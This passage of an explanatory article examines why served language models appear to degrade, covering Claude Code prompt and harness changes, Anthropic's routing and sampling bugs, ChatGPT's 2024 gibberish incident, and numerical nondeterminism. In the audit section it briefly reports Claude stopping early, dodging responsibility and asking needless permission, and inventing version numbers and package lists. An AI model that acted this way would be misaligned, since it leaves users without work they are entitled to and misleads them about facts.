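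Shorter notes likely led to worse code because everything the model writes between tool calls becomes part of the context for its next step. A note such as "the config file overrides this value, so check it first" can steer the next edit, and a strict word limit leaves less room for such notes. Anthropic didn't test this explanation, but it did say that the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time can miss some of these combined effects, because it only measures what that line does alongside all the others. If two lines each cause the same problem, removing either one may change nothing.

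The 3% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether it meant percentage points. If the test had 500 tasks and the model usually solved 70% of them, chance alone would make the gap between two independent runs vary by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, and the rollback was a sensible precaution. But one result of this size can't account for the strength of the complaints, and most of them came before April 16.

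InfoQ relays a Reddit user's claim that the verbosity instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted instructions to keep answers short and concise and not to narrate deliberation. These are different from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so the claim doesn't show that the rollback failed, but it does suggest that other instructions still encouraged brevity.

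### How three changes looked like one decline

The next table follows two people who used Opus 4.6 at the default effort level and sometimes returned to old sessions. The dates come from the postmortem, the changelog and, for the last fix, arknill.

| Dates in 2026 | Max subscriber | Team subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | medium effort | medium effort |
| March 26–April 6 | medium effort, lost reasoning | medium effort, lost reasoning |
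| April 7–9 | medium effort, lost reasoning | lost reasoning |
| April 10–15 | medium effort | none of the three |
| April 16–20 | medium effort, length limit | length limit |
| From April 21 | none of the three | none of the three |

The Team subscriber might have seen the product recover around April 10 and get worse again six days later. The Max subscriber had at least one of the problems for seven weeks. A third person, who chose high effort and started a new session for every task, would have had no trouble from these changes until the length limit was added. If the three had talked in early April, they would have accurately described their own experiences but disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

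Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, Fortune (2026) reported when the postmortem came out. According to arknill, the changelog never mentioned the code that cleared old reasoning, the fix for that code, or the length limit.

### Stella Laurenzo's audit

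The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. In a GitHub post quoted by TechRadar, she wrote that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" and had become less effective since about February. She based her assessment on an analysis of 6,852 session files, with 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) appears to present the same analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it using benvanik's own session logs from January 30 to April 1.

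| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimates how much the model was thinking from the length of the signature attached to each block of thinking in the logs. Where the thinking text was visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after mid-March.

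Some of this fits the postmortem well, since Anthropic's documentation suggests that lower effort leads to less thinking, fewer reads and quicker edits. But the logs end on April 1, so they include about a week of the clearing bug and none of the length limit. This rules out InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms "align closely" with all three causes.

Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort, so that change can't explain the early decline. Cherny suggested another cause in his reply to the audit, in the April 6 Hacker News thread *Issue*. On February 9, Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it thinks on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. If this caused the early decline, new weights were involved as well as a new setting, and the postmortem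 doesn't cover it.

The audit's author rejected this explanation in the same thread, saying that Claude Code had been running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither the lower default nor adaptive thinking could explain the results, but the author didn't say when they took effect.

He blamed a hidden limit on how much Claude could think for subscribers, which varied with the load on Anthropic's servers. His evidence for this is weak. If Anthropic had been rationing thinking at busy times, Claude should have thought more outside working hours. In his data from March 8 on, its estimated thinking was about 18% shorter outside working hours. Some of the hourly figures come from very few samples, such as 13 for 1 a.m. Anthropic denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models.

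The audit also links the decline to an early March change that hid the model's thinking from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that missing text in the stored logs had probably misled the analysis. That is a fair objection to this link, but it doesn't explain the estimated drop in late February, when all the thinking was still visible.

His way of working had changed too. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and his requests to the API rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Different tasks need different amounts of reading, so part of the shift may come from the change in his work. The baseline is also small, since the percentages in the audit imply roughly 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one.

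One of the most widely quoted numbers is even weaker evidence. A script flagged Claude for trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission 173 times after March 8, and never before. But the author built the script in response to this behaviour and says it wasn't needed during the good period, so the earlier zero may mean only that the script wasn't running yet. The audit is good evidence that one demanding user's sessions went much worse in March than in early February, but it can't establish why.

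A comment Cherny posted about two weeks before the postmortem suggests that the postmortem's list may be incomplete. He looked at five bad sessions that a user had sent in and found that all of them had used high effort. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had assigned too little reasoning to the faulty turns, and he suggested turning it off for the time being. One user reported a big improvement after doing so, but the user who had sent in the sessions kept getting poor results. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

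### Other confirmed faults in the harness

Anthropic's changelog for April 2026 contains several smaller faults of the same general type. They appear among dozens of routine fixes, with no estimate of how many people they affected:

- Claude Code could fail to save part of a conversation without warning, so the history was incomplete when the user resumed it (fixed April 2).
- It didn't save messages that the user typed while Claude was working (fixed April 8).
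- When a user resumed a large session, it could load an abandoned branch of the conversation instead of the current one (fixed April 10).
- Subscribers who had turned off usage reporting got a cache that lasted five minutes instead of an hour (fixed April 14).
- Warnings about code from before an edit could appear after it, which led the model to reread files it had just changed (fixed April 16).

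Most of these faults changed the model's input, while the short-lived cache raised the cost of sending that input. A user who lost history would probably have said that Claude was forgetting things, as people did with the clearing bug.

Opus 4.7 had a related problem at launch. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's calculations did not use the model's full context window of a million tokens, so it compacted conversations too early and lost detail it still had room for. According to arknill, Claude Code had assumed a window of 200,000 tokens. The fix let conversations grow much longer before compaction, which arknill says raised some users' token use fivefold overnight.

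## How can faults in the serving stack corrupt the output of a sound model?

The faults in Grok and Claude Code mostly changed the model's input. A model can also give a bad answer to the right input when the request reaches the wrong server, a kernel returns wrong numbers, or the sampler picks a token it should have excluded. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly explained faults of this kind, OpenAI in seven sentences and Anthropic in a long engineering report.

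### ChatGPT's night of nonsense

On the evening of February 20, 2024, US time, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* describes replies that mixed English, Spanish and gibberish, and others that repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* includes an example in which the chatbot offers to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type".

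Many answers started coherently but became incoherent partway through. A commenter on Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) noticed that one answer began in good Spanglish, slipped into French near the end of the first paragraph, and was impossible to follow after that.

OpenAI's status page for the incident, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), shows that the company was investigating at 23:40 UTC and had identified the issue seven minutes later. Sources differ on how long the problem lasted. The status page lists ChatGPT as operating normally at 07:14 UTC, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Gizmodo puts the resolution nine hours later, at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, which is consistent with the "over 16 hours" in Firstpost's *Haunted AI* (2024).

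OpenAI blamed an unspecified "optimization to the user experience" for the bug. A language model produces text by choosing numbers that map to tokens, and OpenAI said the bug made the model choose slightly wrong numbers, which turned its answers into nonsense. According to OpenAI, some of the kernels running the model gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations.

A GPU configuration could mean the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the work, or both. A kernel that works on one configuration can fail on another, for instance because it splits the data into pieces of the wrong size. If the failure affected only some configurations, two people could have asked the same question at the same moment and received one good answer and one bad one.

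The explanation leaves open where the error entered. There are at least three candidates:

- The forward pass may have produced wrong logits, from which the sampler then drew correctly.
- The logits may have been right, and a kernel used in sampling may have picked the wrong token.
- The model may have picked the right token, and the software may have turned its number into the wrong piece of text.

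OpenAI's comparison with something "lost in translation" suggests that the fault was in converting tokens to text, but the symptoms don't fit that well. If only that conversion had failed, the model's own context would have contained the correct tokens, and users would have seen a kind of substitution cipher from the first word on. An error in the forward pass or in sampling explains the gradual decay better. Each wrong token goes back into the context, so the model continues from damaged text, and its next choices get worse even at steps where the kernels work correctly.

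The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" is also odd if it refers to token numbers, because neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary can stand for unrelated words, so even a small error can produce the wrong word entirely. A logit or a probability can be slightly wrong. This favours the first candidate a little, though OpenAI may have chosen its words loosely for a general audience.

OpenAI's account points to a fault in the calculation itself, but before it came out, users suspected the temperature setting. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* discusses this setting, which one user described as "almost completely unstable" above 1.5. A very high temperature does produce this sort of word salad, so the two causes would look much the same to users. If the temperature had been wrong, however, the kernels would have correctly carried out a bad setting.

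OpenAI gave no figures either, so nobody outside the company knows what share of users or answers the bug spoiled.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic's three bugs are much better documented. They overlapped in August and September 2025, and the dates and rates below come from Anthropic's postmortem.

| Bug | Models | Dates | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | from August 5; fix deployed September 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
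| Rare tokens given a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 (Opus), August 25–September 2 (Sonnet) | none |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku) or September 12 (Opus 3) | none |

The last row has two dates because Anthropic's summary of the third bug dates the deployment to August 25, while its detailed explanation gives August 26. The later date is probably right, since Anthropic's September 9 status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), also gives August 26 as the start of the fault.

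The first bug was in routing. Anthropic had set up separate servers for a version of Sonnet 4 it was preparing with a context window of a million tokens. From August 5, the router sent some ordinary short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

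About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is much higher than 0.8% or even 16% because it is a share of users, and people send many messages when working with a coding agent.

The average rate also hides big differences between people, because Anthropic's routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages were likely, but not certain, to stay on the same server. Suppose 0.8% of the messages in 1,000 conversations of 50 messages each, or 400 messages, go to the wrong servers. If the router chose afresh for every message, about 330 conversations would contain a misrouted message, usually just one. If each conversation stayed with the server that took its first message, 8 conversations would consist entirely of misrouted messages and the other 992 would have none. The real pattern lay somewhere between these two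 cases.

The platform a customer used to reach Claude mattered even more. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting models, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or 4 requests in a million. These rates are consistent with the mixed reports in a Hacker News thread on the postmortem, where one commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had never noticed a problem, while others complained of a serious decline.

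Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4. It finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and to Bedrock by September 18.

The postmortem gives no reason why the long-context servers were worse at short requests, but outsiders have offered two. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that these servers ran a model with additional training to handle long inputs. A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested that they compressed the key-value cache or used sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some of the earlier ones. Either shortcut would make inputs of a million tokens practical but could reduce accuracy somewhat.

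Neither guess is confirmed. If Kellogg is right, the misrouted users got different weights under the name Sonnet 4, even though Anthropic had not changed any model's weights. Under the commenter's explanation, every server could have had the same weights.

### When GPT-5's router broke

A router failure at OpenAI affected which model people got. When the company launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it gave ChatGPT an automatic router. According to VentureBeat, this router assigns each prompt to one of four variants of GPT-5 (regular, mini, nano or pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. Anthropic's router, by contrast, had to find the right server for a model the user had already chosen.

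Many early users found GPT-5 disappointing. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025; also in Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025).

Altman didn't specify which variant answered while the switch was broken. The most likely explanation is that hard questions meant for a reasoning mode went to a faster one instead. In that case, users would have had good reason to complain even if every variant worked perfectly.

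The outage was probably not the only cause. In the same post, Altman announced changes to the "decision boundary", the rule for which prompts go where, so that people would get the right model more often. This implies that the router had also been sending some prompts to the wrong model while it was running. He also promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Without that information, a person who gets a weak answer can't tell whether the stronger model is at fault or the router sent the prompt to a weaker one.

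### Tokens that should have been rare

Anthropic's second bug came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers behind its own API. On August 25, the company deployed a runtime performance optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the given context. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

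Ordinary rounding can't explain this. A token with a one-in-a-million probability reaches 50% only if its logit rises by about 14 relative to the others. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit of that size moves it by at most about 0.06 and changes the token's odds by about 6%. The error must have been far larger. For example, the software may have read one token's logit from the place where another's was stored, but Anthropic hasn't explained the mechanism.

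Anthropic issued its first public notice before it had worked out that there were three bugs. It reported "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code" for Opus 4.1 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). Anthropic attributed the problems, which lasted from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28 (56.5 hours), to a rollout of its inference stack. The dates match those of the second bug.

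Malformed responses and failed tool calls are also consistent with a serving fault. A tool call has to follow a strict format, so a stray character that would merely look odd in prose can make the call unreadable to the harness.

Anthropic identified the cause and rolled the change back on September 2. It then added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The tests should catch a Thai greeting if one appears again, but they probably wouldn't catch a wrong English word.

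A few weeks later, OpenAI found a bug with a very similar symptom in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reproduces an answer about a programming function that switches from English to Korean in its last sentence. The company traced the problem to a bug in its constrained sampling, the step that forces output into a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, so the model sometimes continued in another language. OpenAI estimated that this happened in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

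In the Claude case, the serving software gave rare tokens a high probability, whereas in the Codex case the model itself may have correctly calculated the probability of a Korean word, given the strange sequence that came before it. A user who saw a foreign word in an answer could not tell which had happened.

OpenAI's engineers also tested Codex on each type of hardware in use. Some of the older machines performed slightly worse, and the company removed them. It didn't explain what was wrong with them.

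### How Claude's most likely token disappeared

The third Claude bug was the hardest to find. Its history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting that should always select that token.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude is too large for one chip, so it runs on a group of TPU chips that have to coordinate to rank the possible next tokens. Anthropic's code computed the probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that does these operations works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps. XLA, the compiler that translates the code into instructions for the chip, may keep some intermediate results in fp32 when that is faster, and Google's source code for XLA allows this by default. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the highest probability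 sometimes used different values for it.

A small example shows how this can remove a token. It illustrates the principle and isn't Anthropic's code. A bf16 number keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, as PyTorch's tutorial on precision demonstrates, so between 0.25 and 0.5 the available values are about 0.002 apart. Suppose the two most likely tokens have these probabilities:

| | Exact probability | Stored in bf16 |
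|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.4005 | 0.4004 |
| Token B | 0.4000 | 0.4004 |

One part of the program computes the highest token probability in fp32 and gets 0.4005. Another part keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. Token A has 0.4004, so the program rejects it, and it rejects token B for the same reason, even though the two should share 80% of the probability.

The extra precision did harm only because one side of the comparison lacked it. If both parts had used bf16, the program would have found a tie at 0.4004 and kept both tokens. If both had used fp32, it would have correctly kept only token A.

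Such a fault is also intermittent. If the highest probability in the example were 0.4000, it would round up to 0.4004 in bf16 and pass the test. The token disappears only when its probability rounds down, which depends on the last digits of a number that changes at every step.

In December 2024, Anthropic deployed a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025, its engineers traced the cause and concluded that the compiler was behaving as designed. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and to treat tokens near the top-p threshold more accurately. They also removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary after the rewrite.

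But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault that none of them knew about, in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. Sorting a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens at every step is slow, particularly when the scores are spread over many chips. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains that the approximate method divides the values into buckets, keeps only the best value from each, and then sorts those.

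This method makes mistakes by design. If two high-ranking tokens fall into the same bucket, the lower one is lost. When n tokens compete for places in L buckets at random, the token ranked r-th survives only if none of the r − 1 better tokens shares its bucket:

P(token of rank r survives) = (1 − 1/L)^(r−1)

With 400 buckets, the 40th-ranked token survives about 91% of the time and the 10th about 98%. The average over the top 40 is about 95%, which is also the default target in JAX, the library that provides the operation. The top-ranked token always survives because it is the best in whichever bucket it lands in. For that token, r − 1 is zero, so the formula gives exactly 100%.

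A correct approximation can therefore drop a few improbable tokens with little effect, but it can never drop the most probable one. Anthropic found that its TPU servers did drop it because XLA had compiled the operation incorrectly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the result was completely wrong. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

Since batch sizes vary with traffic, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. This is probably because compilers often merge neighbouring operations. Printing an intermediate result can change which operations the compiler merges, and so remove the fault the engineer is trying to inspect.

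Low-level code of this kind is known to have faults that appear only at certain input sizes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examines kernels with the sort of errors that language models make when writing such code. Faulty kernels could pass a test that compared their output with that of a correct version on a few samples of one fixed size. The paper recommends testing sizes near the boundaries. For example, a kernel that processes numbers in blocks of 128 may handle 256 numbers correctly but mishandle the last two of 258.

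Short accounts of the Claude bug tend to merge two problems. Kellogg, for instance, describes it as a mixed-precision bug. According to Anthropic, mixed precision caused the problem of December 2024, which engineers correctly fixed with a rewrite. That rewrite exposed a faulty top-k operation, which degraded Claude's output in August 2025.

Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, the latter after user reports that fit the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. As a lasting fix, it switched to exact top-k, whose performance penalty had become much smaller, and moved some more operations to fp32. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

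The repair also changed Claude's output slightly, though the weights stayed the same. Anthropic warned that exact top-k might include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few developers might want to adjust their settings.

### What a missing token does to an answer

Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities in the second column, and the sampler loses the first token. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The numbers are again invented.

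| Token | Correct probability | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 6% | 60% |
| C | 3% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 10% |

Token B's probability has risen from about one in seventeen to more than half. The model's logits are still correct, so a developer who inspected the weights or activations at this step would find nothing wrong.

Losing the most probable continuation does the most harm where the model is most certain. In the middle of a sentence, several words may be about equally good, and losing the best one may only change "big" to "large". After an opening bracket in code, or halfway through a person's name, there is often only one acceptable continuation. The model may give it a probability of 99.9%, and if it is lost, the sampler has to pick a wrong one.

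This fault is also harder to recognize than the second bug, which raised the probability of rare tokens and so put Thai into English answers. Dropping the top token usually promotes the runner-up, which tends to be a plausible word in the right language. Readers would be more likely to think that Claude had become careless than that it had broken down.

Even a rare fault of this type reaches most long answers. If it strikes independently at 1% of steps, the chance that it strikes at least once in an answer of 200 tokens is:

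1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

If a serving fault gives each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong token. A 2,000-token answer to a coding task will almost certainly contain some, with about 20 on average. Tests with short answers would therefore make the fault look much milder than it was for people doing long tasks.

Anthropic didn't publish a rate for this bug, as a commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out, so the 1% is only an assumption. The real faults probably came in clusters, because they depended on the batch size. That would leave more answers untouched and damage the others more heavily. Many of the wrong choices would have done no lasting harm. Anthropic says Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which is one reason its evaluations missed the problem.

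The second and third bugs did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, so for about ten days the same model could make strange mistakes on one company's platform while working properly on another's. InfoQ (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the harm to development speed and customers. Using three kinds gives Anthropic more code to get right, but it also meant that a fault in the TPU code affected only the TPUs.

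### Similar faults in open-source engines

Companies rarely publish the faults in their serving software, but open-source engines have public bug trackers. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 929 bugs from five such engines. Most made the software crash, which alerts the operator to a problem. But of the 664 bugs that occurred while an engine was running a model, 121 (about 18%) produced unexpected output instead.

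The output text itself was at fault in 102 of these cases, which the researchers sorted by visible symptom. Garbled characters were the most common, at 36%, followed by text that made no sense, at 20%. In other cases, engines gave inconsistent answers with all randomness turned off, stopped too early, never stopped, or repeated themselves. One bug made the output repeat the letter "e". ChatGPT showed several of these symptoms in a single night.

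Some of the bugs let one person's request interfere with another's. In the engine llama.cpp, a sampling method called Mirostat keeps a running value that it adjusts as it picks tokens. Separate jobs mistakenly shared one copy of this value, so each job could disturb the others' settings.

Faults in the key-value cache can also corrupt output. Two popular serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, divide the cache into small blocks of memory and keep a table of which blocks belong to which request. Requests that begin with the same text, such as a common system prompt, can share the blocks for that text to save work, but they must not write to those blocks.

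*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 past bugs in which the two engines broke rules of this kind. In a simplified example based on one of them, two requests both begin with "It is" and share the block for those words. The engine moves the second request's writing position back by two places and overwrites the values for "is" with those for a new word, "job". Both requests, and any later one that reuses the block, then get the values for "job" where the text has "is".

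In another example, the engine releases a block while the cache still lists it as holding "It is", then gives the block to a new request, which fills it with "I see". The next user whose prompt begins with "It is" gets an answer based partly on the text from that other request. The user's prompt and the model's weights are both correct, and the same prompt sent to a fresh server would get a normal answer.

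Neither mistake causes a crash, and general tools for finding memory errors miss these bugs, because the engine stays within the memory it is allowed to use. Cheong and colleagues built a checker that tracks which request may use each block, and it found eight more violations in vLLM and SGLang that nobody had reported.

Faults are hardest to recognize when the text stays fluent. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 70 resolved cases in which vLLM or SGLang produced worse output without any error message. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored lower on standard tests. In one case, vLLM misapplied sliding-window attention, which limits some layers of Google's Gemma 3 model to the most recent part of the context. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

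One example is a simple problem about a sandwich order. A reference program running Gemma 3 correctly added up the food as 15 + 3 + 2 and got a total of $29. vLLM, running the same model, produced the same three opening lines with the same correct subtotals, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100. Someone who saw only vLLM's answer could wrongly conclude that Gemma 3 was bad at arithmetic.

Gu and colleagues also sorted the cases by cause. The resulting shares cover only bugs that people reported and developers resolved, so they don't measure how often an average user gets a bad answer.

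| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic of the serving engine itself | 30.6% |
| The engine's version of the model, including its settings and chat templates | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

In the last group of cases, the code did what its developers intended, and rounding alone made the output worse.

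## How much do identical weights vary between servers when nothing is broken?

Rounding differences also occur on servers that are working correctly, so two people can ask the same model the same question at temperature 0 and get different answers. To show that a served model has become worse, you therefore need to know how much its output normally varies.

### Why other people's traffic changes the logits

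A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

A model's logits come from sums with thousands of terms. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example with only eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

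A GPU can divide a sum among many cores, but the forward pass of a language model normally avoids adding their results in whatever order they finish. Engineers often blame that kind of parallel addition for variation in a model's output, because it can change the total from run to run. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit each time.

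Batch size does change the result. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to calculate. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Users can't see or control the batch size, because it depends on other people's traffic. CPUs and TPUs have the same problem.

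The key-value cache can also affect the order of additions. Suppose an attention kernel processes 128 positions in blocks of 32, which takes four blocks. If 80 of the positions are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those and two for the other 48. The sums are then grouped differently, which may change the last digits of the result.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

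Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. A tiny change in the logits has no visible effect when one token is far ahead, but it can decide between two that are almost tied, and the answers can then diverge further.

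The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It had to replace only the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for every batch size, even where another would be faster. For attention, it split the context into pieces of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 positions always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

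Making the output deterministic slowed the software down. On one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with a smaller Qwen model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had not optimized it much, so the gap could shrink. But batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on a different GPU or software version, so they would not by themselves make Claude's output identical across the three kinds of chip it runs on.

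Commercial APIs vary too. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the logprobs for the first token of the reply. Each token's logprob fluctuated around an average.

### Two correct programs with the same weights

The most detailed measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns to make high-scoring answers more likely. A fast serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs the model to generate the answers. Separate training software then recalculates the probability of each token to decide how to update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, so their probabilities should match, but they differ slightly, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch.

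In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared vLLM with a standard training program, both running in bf16. They tested a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. At 6,000 points in generated texts, they compared the logprobs the two programs gave to the most likely tokens, for a total of about 1.5 million pairs for each model.

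| Gap between the two programs | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of gaps above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Share of gaps above 1 | 0.0001% | 1.52% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Rounding explains the dense model's small gaps. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that each contain many groups of weights, called experts, and in each of these layers a small router picks a few experts for each token. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so different weights process the token. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture-of-experts model.

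The two programs selected different experts in at least one layer at 92% of the positions that Yu and colleagues checked. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same share, 94% of tokens, with a newer model and different software.

The gaps were wider where expert choices differed in more layers, but even where the choices matched in every layer, the gaps were about three times as wide as in the dense model, possibly because differences at earlier tokens carried over. Ma and colleagues tested the role of routing by recording the serving engine's choices and making the training software use the same experts. This reduced the mismatch, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model. Different choices of expert therefore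 seem to cause most of the extra variation.

Yu and colleagues also measured the shift in log-odds for the tokens that the model wrote, about 12 million per model. The next table converts some of their figures into probabilities for a downward shift, although shifts can go either way.

| Size of shift | A 50% token falls to | A 99% token falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (standard deviation, dense) | 47.5% | 98.9% |
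| 0.29 (standard deviation, mixture of experts) | 42.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.69 (exceeded by 1 token in 1,000, dense) | 33.3% | 98.0% |
| 2.04 (exceeded by 1 token in 1,000, mixture of experts) | 11.5% | 92.8% |

A typical shift hardly affects a token whose probability is close to 100%, but it matters more when the top candidates have similar probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an answer to a maths problem. The serving engine generated "The problem states that", whereas the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break in place of "that".

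Small gaps also add up over a long answer. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the mismatch to the coarse rounding of bf16. When they ran both the training and inference programs in fp16, another 16-bit format that represents numbers eight times more finely, the mismatch over whole answers became about 24 times smaller.

The finer format did not make the model clearly better at maths, though. Qi and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on two maths competitions, AMC and AIME, with 32 answers to each question. They ran each test twice, with limits of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

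| Format | AMC 2023, 8K | AIME 2024, 8K | AMC 2023, 32K | AIME 2024, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 50.4% | 22.6% | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| fp16 | 50.6% | 20.1% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| fp32 | 51.5% | 22.3% | 62.4% | 28.4% |

The largest difference in any column is 2.5 percentage points, and no format is best in every column. Each AIME 2024 score is based on 960 answers to 30 problems, and chance alone can change the score by a point or more.

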